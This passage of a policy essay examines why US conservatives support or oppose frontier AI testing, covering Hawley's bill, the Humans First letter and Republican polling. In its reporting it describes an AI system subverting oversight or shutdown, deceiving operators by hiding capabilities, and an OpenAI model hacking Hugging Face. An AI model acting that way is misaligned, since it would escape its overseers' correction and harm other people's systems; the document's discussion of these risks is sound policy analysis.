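Distrust of powerful companies does not always lead to support for government testing. Stokes, who builds AI writing tools, also dislikes concentrated power, but he thinks the largest developers use warnings about danger to win rules that suit them. He wants AI that anyone can run and change on their own computer. Frontier safety rules could make that harder, because a developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it.

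### The security argument

The security argument is that the government should examine AI models before the public gets them, because some can help people make weapons or break into computer networks, and a model might also act against its operators. This argument doesn't depend on religious belief or a particular view of billionaires.

Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal wrote this into the testing bill they introduced in September 2025. The text, U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), uses the same computing threshold as SB 53. It defines a loss-of-control scenario as one in which an AI system does any of several things, including:

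- altering its safety constraints without authorisation;
- pursuing goals different from those its designers or operators intended;
- subverting oversight or shutdown mechanisms.

A separate definition covers "scheming", when a system deceives its operators, for instance by hiding what it can do. The Republican senator's bill therefore contains the researchers' own concerns. But parts of the first definition are very loose. It also covers a system that "deviates from rules established by human designers or operators", which includes any chatbot that ignores an instruction about the length of a reply.

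The bill would require developers to take part in the Energy Department's tests and hand over their code, training data or model weights on request. Anyone who released a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. But a developer that complied could release a model even if it did badly in the tests. The department would report to Congress on options for permanent oversight, which could include licensing and nationalisation.

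### The Humans First letter

On May 15, 2026, Humans First sent Trump a letter that went further than Hawley's bill. The signatories asked for "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of potentially dangerous frontier systems before release, according to Axios. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* reports that they wanted Trump to impose this by executive order. Bannon, Kremer, Steinhauser and Toscano signed the letter. WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of 'potentially dangerous' AI systems* reports that around three dozen church leaders also signed, about half of all signatories.

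The letter compares frontier AI to nuclear material and aircraft, which nobody may use without official approval. It distinguishes such systems from "simple chatbots used for homework help", in a passage quoted in Gizmodo's *Steve Bannon petitions Trump to review new AI models before their release*. New York state senator Andrew Gounardes drew roughly the same distinction for his colleagues when they passed the RAISE Act. The dangers the letter describes mainly involve people misusing a model, for example to design a bioweapon, break into infrastructure or manipulate financial markets. The letter is therefore better evidence of conservative worry about catastrophic risk in general than about machines escaping control.

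The organisations behind some of the signatures have wider interests. In its own open letter to Trump, Vance and Congress, *Demand Transparency and Accountability in AI Now*, the Alliance for Secure AI asks how to ensure openness in "high-risk AI labs" and what will happen to work and education. Toscano's chief interest is the family. In *Inside 'the Most Brutal Fight in Washington'* (Mitchell, 2026), he proposes a government working group on technology and the family, and a council that would give religious Americans a say in AI policy. He could support frontier testing as one more check on Silicon Valley without ranking extinction among his main fears.

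### Anger at censorship as a reason for rules

Kremer is the clearest example of someone who combines the censorship complaint with a demand for safety rules. A founder of the Tea Party movement and of Women for Trump, she helped obtain the permit for the rally that preceded the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021. In an April opinion piece in The Washington Times (2026), she wrote that "the same billionaires who censored conservatives for years" now expected to speak for Trump's movement on AI. She complained that they had silenced Trump after the 2020 election and banned people who questioned the official account of COVID-19. She also warned that cyberattacks, help for terrorists and "losing control of the AI systems entirely" threatened human extinction, and ended by calling for "commonsense regulations and safeguards".

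Kremer believes that companies that abused their power over social media cannot be trusted with a more powerful technology, so she wants the government to restrain them. The Senate Commerce Committee started from similar complaints about censorship but became suspicious of new AI agencies. The difference may be that Kremer blames the platforms' owners, while the committee blamed federal officials and so was wary of giving them more power.

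Kremer's example shows that the two positions are compatible, but not that one produced the other. She was complaining about deleted posts and closed accounts, not left-leaning chatbots, and she does not give censorship as her reason for taking up the cause. She told the Washington Examiner, for *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), that she became involved because of stories about chatbots that manipulated children or helped adults commit crimes or kill themselves. Anger at censorship may have been her way of explaining the issue to Trump's supporters rather than her own motive.

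Hawley had also long accused platforms of silencing conservatives before he proposed testing AI. His bill lists a "significant erosion of civil liberties" among the incidents the government should look for, though it doesn't mention political speech. Senator Marsha Blackburn has gone furthest towards putting both concerns in one law. Mitchell describes her planned "Trump America AI Act" as a single federal rulebook with protections for "children, creators, conservatives, and communities".

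Stokes writes that "Big Tech's chatbots are woke" and blames the people who rate a model's answers during training, but he treats this as a separate issue from superintelligence. He compares Christians who talk of summoning demons to boys telling ghost stories around a campfire. He says he dismisses such fears because he does not particularly believe in superintelligence, so his doubts do not depend on his complaint about woke chatbots.

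Some people on the right object to Hawley's approach on free speech grounds without complaining about woke AI. A writer at Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that Hawley's plans would make technology companies answer to politicians and bureaucrats, many of whom would like people and chatbots to be "less free to speak".

### The accelerationists' reply

Accelerationists on the right have accused Humans First of promoting censorship. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* calls the group "a censorship vehicle" built by effective altruists, members of the philanthropic movement that Hegseth had attacked in the dispute with Anthropic. It argues that when effective altruists want to regulate speech, "they call it safety", and predicts that no conservatives would be among the people writing and enforcing the resulting standards.

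The strong version of the causal claim requires conservatives to make this argument against frontier rules, and here one conservative does. But the Dossier names no provision that would restrict political opinions, and most of the dangers in the letter to Trump have nothing to do with speech. The exceptions are "election integrity" and targeted disinformation. An official who had to approve models on those grounds might well examine their output about elections, and Kremer, who denies that Trump lost in 2020, would be unlikely to welcome the result under a Democratic president. A list of dangers as narrow as the one in SB 53 would answer the objection.

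Other replies have little to do with censorship. The Dossier also predicts that limiting development would mean losing the race with China. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has dismissed talk of existential risk. In August 2026 David Sacks accused Anthropic's Dario Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license drivers. Kahn (2026) answered in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation.

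Much of the criticism is about who the activists are. In *Fake MAGA?*, an article in the conservative Daily Wire, Berrien points out that Humans First used an online organising service for progressive causes and that its early staff included a climate campaigner and someone who had turned out voters for Kamala Harris. Nathan Leamer, who helps run the advocacy arm of the accelerationist group Leading the Future, compared Kremer to a leader of the storming of the Bastille.

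### Who pays, and who listens

The critics are right about where Humans First came from. Two people from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risk, incorporated the group in January 2026. The center lent it money, and it launched in March with a left-wing and a right-wing branch. Transformer reports that Kremer had not repaid the loan by the summer and would not disclose its size. By early 2024, the center had received more than $10.5 million from Coefficient Giving, a funder rooted in effective altruism and backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is also its own main funder. Kremer replies that she has never taken money from Moskovitz and does not know him.

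Given this history, the group's existence is weak evidence of a spontaneous conservative revolt. Its members may still be sincere, because a donor can look for people who already agree. Hawley introduced his testing bill months before Humans First existed. Even the Dossier accepts that Bannon's scepticism may be genuine, and accuses the organisers of having "harvested" such views rather than created them. The sceptics' opponents have far more money. According to Woolf, Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and others pledged $200 million in August 2025 to two political committees that would oppose sceptics of AI in the midterms.

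Criticism of the group's ties did have an effect. In April 2026 Humans First dropped its left-wing branch and presented itself as purely conservative, a decision Transformer attributes in significant part to the attacks. Kremer calls the change practical, since each side distrusts the other's politicians. Allen, who had wanted a nonpartisan movement, left. This fits the weak version of the claim, except that the damaging label was "effective altruist" rather than "woke", and the main complaint was about left-wing money.

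The signatories also aren't a representative sample of Republicans, because they are activists, pastors and broadcasters who chose to sign. Tim Estes, who runs a company that makes the internet safer for children, told Mitchell that "80% plus" of Trump's base didn't share the accelerationists' views, but he cited no survey.

These conservatives have been better at blocking measures than at passing them. Bannon and others pressed Blackburn's office to abandon her compromise on the moratorium, and she did. But three days after Axios published the letter to Trump, he called off even a voluntary review, and the order he signed in June ruled out the licensing that the signatories wanted. The signatories may have added to the pressure for some order, but the security officials and AI companies that favoured one had easier access to Trump.

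Humans First then turned to data centres, which have more opponents. At a protest it co-hosted in New Jersey that summer, the people who spoke to Transformer knew little about the group beyond its name. They included both Democrats and Republicans, and they had come to stop a data centre from being built. A large crowd at such an event is weak evidence of support for testing frontier models.

Hawley has more formal power than the activists. In September 2026, as chairman of a Senate subcommittee, he opened an investigation into the OpenAI system that had hacked Hugging Face. He told OpenAI that he would also examine "growing allegations of the existential risk of new AI products", according to CyberScoop, and demanded its internal communications by October 1. He then held what his office's *Big Tech* page calls the first Senate hearing on rogue AI attacks. He and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut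 Democrat, also announced a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents liable when the agents hack into other people's systems.

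## What surveys show about Republican voters and officials

Polls reach Republicans beyond the activists who signed the Humans First letter. In recent polls, most Republicans favour government testing of powerful models. It is harder to tell whether complaints about woke AI reduced that support, because pollsters rarely asked the same question about frontier safety rules before and after the complaints spread.

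### The party gap before the censorship frame spread

The earliest useful figures come from surveys of local policymakers in the United States in 2022 and 2023. Republican officials supported regulation less than Democratic officials did. The regression coefficient for being a Republican was about −0.36 for AI regulation in general and about −0.31 for rules requiring AI systems to be safe, robust and fair.

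A regression coefficient of −0.36 means that Republican officials scored, on average, 0.36 points lower on the support scale than officials in the comparison group who were similar on the other characteristics in the model. If the scale ran from 1 to 5, that would be about a third of the distance between two neighbouring answers.

The 2022 survey wave came before ChatGPT, so complaints about woke chatbots cannot have caused the gap it found. A similar gap in a 2026 poll is therefore weak evidence that the censorship framing changed anyone's mind.

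Republican officials moved towards majority support for regulation between the two waves, the same period in which conservatives began testing ChatGPT for bias and Marc Andreessen published his essay on AI censorship. ChatGPT had also made AI much more prominent, which may have raised support for rules in both parties, and complaints about censorship could have kept Republican support from rising further. Those complaints also had two more years to spread before Trump's order against woke AI.

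The survey cannot separate support for frontier safety rules from support for rules against discrimination, because its more specific question combined "safe" and "fair". A Republican who objected only to fairness rules would have counted as less supportive of all three aims.

### Safety and bias mitigation in March 2024

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch did separate them in *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025). They surveyed 1,756 Americans through the online panel Prolific on March 1–6, 2024, shortly after the Gemini episode, and 1,800 Germans later that month. The American sample had quotas for age, sex and party.

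Respondents rated how important four features were when choosing an AI service, from 1 (not important at all) to 7 (very important). "Safety" meant measures to stop the AI from producing "illegal, dangerous, or harmful content". Bias mitigation meant efforts to reduce bias and ensure "fairness and equity" across groups. "Aspirational" output meant that the AI would encourage positive social values and show an ideal view of society, which is close to what critics of Gemini accused Google of doing.

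| Feature | Average rating, US | Change per step towards "conservative" | Change per step of support for free speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 6.02 | −0.05 | +0.12 |
| Safety | 5.65 | −0.04 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |
| Bias mitigation | 5.54 | −0.11 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Aspirational output | 4.55 | +0.02 (not significant) | −0.02 (not significant) |

Respondents placed themselves on a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative. The model predicts that the most conservative respondents would rate bias mitigation about 0.66 points lower than the most liberal ones. For safety, the predicted difference is 0.24 points, which could easily be chance. These results are consistent with conservatives objecting to fairness work but not to precautions against harm. The word "equity" in the bias question may have put some conservatives off.

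The contrast is only suggestive. The 95% confidence intervals for the two ideology coefficients overlap (−0.10 to 0.02 for safety and −0.17 to −0.06 for bias mitigation), and Jungherr and Rauchfleisch did not test whether the coefficients differed. They also write that ideology predicts support for aspirational output in the United States, citing a figure of 0.15, but that figure measures how much the relationship differs between the United States and Germany. The coefficient in the American data alone is 0.02.

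More surprisingly, Americans who strongly agreed that people should be able to express any idea, however controversial, valued safety and bias mitigation about as much as other Americans did. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that people may not regard a model's output as equivalent to human speech. If so, the censorship argument had little appeal among ordinary Americans in early 2024.

All four questions are about content and what users want from a service. Someone can want a chatbot that refuses to give bomb-making instructions and still oppose a law requiring its developer to file a safety plan. The survey shows that conservatives distinguished safety from bias mitigation, but it does not measure support for frontier safety rules.

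### Free speech against security in July 2024

The poll that came closest to testing the censorship argument appeared the same month Republicans promised to repeal Biden's AI order. The AI Policy Institute, which favours AI regulation, asked nearly 1,000 people online about positions that Trump and his allies had taken. Robertson (2024) reports the results in *What voters want on AI from Trump*.

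In one question, respondents chose between more secure models, which would help keep advanced AI from China, and less secure models that might protect free speech. JD Vance, then the Republican candidate for vice president, had argued for the free speech side. Respondents preferred security by 43 points, and the parties differed only modestly. In another question, only 31% of Trump voters agreed with Vance that openly available models were a remedy for political bias. These results concern how freely companies should release models. They also set free speech against concern about China, which tends to be strong among Republicans, so they may understate how much respondents cared about speech.

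Poll respondents also said how strictly a second Trump administration should regulate AI. Among Trump voters, 31% wanted the strictest approach and 44% wanted to remove barriers while adding rules to make AI safe, compared with 30% and 35% of Biden voters. Only 3% of Trump voters wanted to abolish all regulation. Yet 43% of Republicans favoured repealing Biden's AI order, 20 points more than among Democrats. This party gap mostly disappeared on the question of how strict the rules should be, which suggests that party loyalty explained much of it.

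Nobody seems to have repeated these questions, but POLITICO asked Trump voters a similar one for its *Poll* (2026), published in May. About three in four wanted either strict rules or broad principles for AI, and 13% wanted the government to stay out. The two strictest answers in 2024 also added up to 75%. The share against any regulation looks larger in 2026, though the answer options differed and 29% of all respondents in 2024 had said they were not sure. The comparison is rough, but it shows no collapse in support over two years in which Trump took office and signed two orders in which he complained about biased AI.

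### How the parties changed places

The longest survey series that reports results by party comes from the Pew Research Center, which recruits its panel by random sampling of home addresses. Pew asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) compares the answers over time.

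| More concerned than excited about AI | 2021 | 2023 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans and Republican leaners | Higher than Democrats | 59% | 50% |
| Democrats and Democratic leaners | 31% | 46% | 51% |

Republican concern about AI fell by nine points while the censorship frame was spreading, and Democratic concern rose. Although this pattern resembles what the strong version predicts, a Republican president who promotes AI explains the fall better. The question measures general unease about AI, not support for any rule, and a Republican who thought chatbots were biased against conservatives would have had a reason to become more concerned.

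In March 2025, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while 54% of Democrats and a third of Republicans trusted the European Union to do so. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that by February 2026 Democrats had become more sceptical than Republicans of the US government's ability to regulate AI. These answers also suggest that people judge AI regulation partly by who would do the regulating. If so, the Senate Commerce Committee's warning about censorious officials would carry less weight with Republican voters while Trump is in office, and possibly more under a Democrat.

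Republicans' opinion of AI companies has also improved since 2024, while Democrats' has worsened, according to an Axios Harris poll reported by The Washington Times (2026). In 2024, the two parties had roughly the same opinion. In the 2026 poll, 44% of Republicans said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year, compared with 35% of Democrats. If the complaint about woke AI had shaped most Republicans' views of the industry, their opinion of the companies should have worsened.

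### Support for testing in 2026

Several organisations polled Republicans in the spring and summer of 2026, while Trump was deciding whether to set up a review of frontier models. The Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with existential risk from AI, released a poll of Republican voters the day after he cancelled the signing. Kahn reports that 79% wanted the government to test models before release and 87% wanted it to have the power to block models that threaten national security. He doesn't give the sample size or the exact questions.

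Morning Consult ran a similar poll, released with its full questionnaire, of 750 Republican voters on May 8–10 for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI safeguards. ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) shows that 71% chose legally required independent security testing for the most advanced systems, 17% preferred voluntary testing by companies, and 12% wanted no testing standards. It also shows that 85% supported independent audits, which Illinois made compulsory for large developers later that year.

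The AI Policy Institute polled 1,007 likely voters on June 10–11, just after Trump signed his voluntary review. *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (Cawley, 2026) gives some of the results by party, and the Star-Telegram gives one more. Two other polls had sponsors that don't campaign on AI. Fox News polled 1,002 registered voters on May 15–18, as Balara (2026) reported in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*. University of Pennsylvania researchers interviewed 1,320 adults from a randomly recruited panel in June and July for the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

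| Poll | Position | Republicans | Democrats | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, in Kahn | Government should test models before release | 79% | Not polled | Frontier safety rules |
| Future of Life Institute, in Kahn | Government should be able to block dangerous models | 87% | Not polled | Frontier safety rules |
| ARI | Law should require independent testing | 71% | Not polled | Frontier safety rules |
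| ARI | Government should be able to delay a dangerous release | 81% | Not polled | Frontier safety rules |
| AI Policy Institute, in Cawley | Tests before release should be required | 72% | 72% | Frontier safety rules |
| AI Policy Institute, in the Star-Telegram | There should be a "formal review process" | 64% | 76% | Frontier safety rules |
| AI Policy Institute, in Cawley | Congress should address loss of control | 82% | 87% | Concern about catastrophic risk |
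| Fox News, in Balara | Public interest should come before innovation | 77% | 83% | Regulation in general |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 58% | 80% | Regulation in general |

None of these questions is about content policy. A majority of Republicans favored regulation in every row, and the gap between the parties ranged from zero to 22 points. It was widest on whether government had done too little, where answers may partly reflect people's opinion of the party in power. The parties were closer on specific safety measures.

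The Annenberg Public Policy Center had asked mostly the same people the same question in February and March. The share of Republicans who thought the government had done too little rose from 53% to 58%, while the share who thought it had done too much rose from 7% to 9%. Both changes could be due to chance. Between the two waves, Anthropic announced Mythos and Trump called off the May signing, and neither event made Republicans noticeably more hostile to regulation.

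In the spring wave of the same research, 47% of Republicans wanted the federal government to take the lead on regulating AI, 15% wanted the states to lead, and 37% were not sure. Among Democrats, 15% also preferred state leadership. Republican legislators who defend their states' right to regulate AI therefore have fewer committed supporters on that point than one might expect from the argument over preemption.

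### Sponsors and wording

Most of the polls on frontier safety rules come from groups that want such rules, and some of their questions made it easy to express support. In one question, ARI told Republicans that Trump was considering a plan to test advanced systems, and about three-quarters supported it. The next question quoted Trump's view that there should be some safeguards. The question on testing required by law came later, so some of the 71% may have thought they were agreeing with the president.

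Another ARI question offered a choice between two remarks by members of Trump's circle. David Sacks had said "We've got to let the private sector cook", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said "We're going to make sure that things stay safe." Respondents preferred Bessent's remark by 71% to 12%, but few people would object to keeping things safe. A further question asked whether the government should review AI as the Food and Drug Administration reviews medicines or should have to approve AI systems before release. The only other option was "neither", which 9% chose. On the more balanced question, which mentioned voluntary testing, 29% had preferred voluntary testing or none.

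Leaving out a "not sure" option also raises measured support. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 80% of 1,690 adults would let the federal government block a risky system, close to the Future of Life Institute's 87% among Republicans. Verasight's published answers on whether companies should have to disclose their safety tests range from strong support to strong opposition and add up to 100%, with no share listed as undecided. In the ARI poll, by contrast, 10% were unsure whether the government should be able to delay a dangerous release.

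For *The AI Safety Majority*, the AI Policy Institute asked voters about federal oversight in eight ways. Five were forced choices that put the strongest objection alongside the case for oversight. Support among all voters ranged from 59% to 78%. National security testing of the most capable models, the version closest to Trump's June order, had the lowest support. If the weak version of the claim is right, security language should help a proposal by avoiding the discredited word "safety". The low support shows no such advantage, but the eight questions differed in more than their labels, and the figures cover voters of all parties, not just Republicans.

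The small number of Republicans surveyed also limits precision. AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) lists 339, with a margin of error of at least five points, compared with 4.2 points for the full sample. The 12-point party gap on a formal review is probably real, but a five-point gap on loss of control could be noise.

Polls on state laws have similar problems. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* describes a 2025 survey of 1,022 voters in which 68% of Republicans opposed the moratorium. The group campaigns for children's safety online, and the question mentioned protections for children, so the result, like the Senate vote, is weak evidence of views on frontier models.

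Sponsorship does not explain the whole pattern. Fox News and POLITICO had no obvious reason to exaggerate Republican support, and both found little support for leaving AI unregulated. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, told POLITICO that Republican voters "by and large are not buying" the idea that no regulation is best. In *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), Change Research tested the main accelerationist argument by asking voters whether they wanted stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to oppose such rules, but more Republicans favoured them than opposed them.

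### Experiments on messages and rules

A brief search of the research literature and the web found no experiment that tested whether the censorship frame lowers Republicans' support for frontier safety rules, though it could have missed one. Such an experiment would be the most direct evidence on the strong version, at least for voters. Researchers have run experiments on related subjects.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 Americans, in December 2025. In a conjoint experiment, respondents chose between pairs of invented proposals whose features varied at random, which lets researchers measure the effect of each feature separately. The proposals differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international.

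Respondents favored safety over innovation by 12 points, about four times the effect of either other feature, and Americans were among those with the strongest preference for safety. People's position on the left–right scale predicted neither their support for regulating AI nor the kind of rules they chose. Those who saw AI as risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally tended to prefer safety more strongly.

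This finding on ideology is limited evidence about Republicans because Lundgren and Tallberg pooled all seven countries, and Americans made up only a seventh of the sample. "Left" and "right" mean different things in China, Brazil and the United States, and party affiliation can divide people in ways that a left–right scale does not capture. The experiment measured attitudes to regulating AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, and included no questions on content policy or frontier safety rules.

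*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an experiment on 2,142 Americans in which positive messages about AI's effect on the environment reduced support for AI regulation. Messages about censorship might do the same, but they give people a reason to distrust AI's makers rather than a reason to like AI. Some conservatives, such as Amy Kremer, respond to that distrust by demanding safeguards.

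In July and August 2025, the University of Maryland had 1,202 adults read arguments for and against a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, then asked whether they favoured it. Among Republicans, 75% did, compared with 77% of Democrats. Overall support was 74%, down from 81% in 2024. The treaty concerns weapons rather than frontier models, but the result shows that Republicans can support an AI restriction even after reading the case against it.

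The research most directly about frontier safety rules used focus groups. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes sessions in July and August in which conservatives and liberals recorded their reactions to messages as they heard them. The proposed rules included government testing, incident reports and a kill switch. In the first round, participants supported these rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei did not move conservatives, but the story of the OpenAI model that hacked Hugging Face made the danger much more believable to participants in the second round.

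After hearing about the risks, conservatives in these small groups were "grudgingly willing" to accept regulation. They preferred specific measures to "more regulation" as an idea because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some of the men also feared that China would not restrain itself. Participants themselves thus voiced two of the rival explanations for Republican resistance. The script against regulation included promises of gains in health, food and the economy, but no argument that safety rules were a form of censorship. Groups this small can suggest why people react as they do, but they cannot show how many Republicans would react the same way.

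### How much voters care

Voters can support testing in a poll without giving it further thought. Balara reports that 77% of voters called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, but pollsters had just raised the subject, and calling it urgent did not commit them to anything. Most participants in the Engagious groups had not heard of the Hugging Face incident before the session, although members of Congress had already cited it in support of two bills.

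The Institute for Family Studies, whose Michael Toscano signed the Humans First letter, tried to measure whether the issue could affect votes. Its *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* reports that Trump voters in Republican states were more supportive of candidates who would regulate AI companies and make them liable for harm. They also agreed more with messages from Senator Josh Hawley and Pope Leo XIV than with one from Marc Andreessen. But a choice between hypothetical candidates who differ on AI leaves out the abortion, immigration and tax policies that decide most real votes. Liability for harm is also a broader subject than frontier safety.

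The share of Republicans who opposed building data centres nearby rose from 39% to 54% between the two waves of the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey. A data centre can affect a neighbour's view and electricity bill, but most people will never see a safety plan. Republican politicians therefore probably risk less by ignoring voters on frontier testing than on data centres, which leaves more room for donors, the president or the censorship argument to influence their votes.
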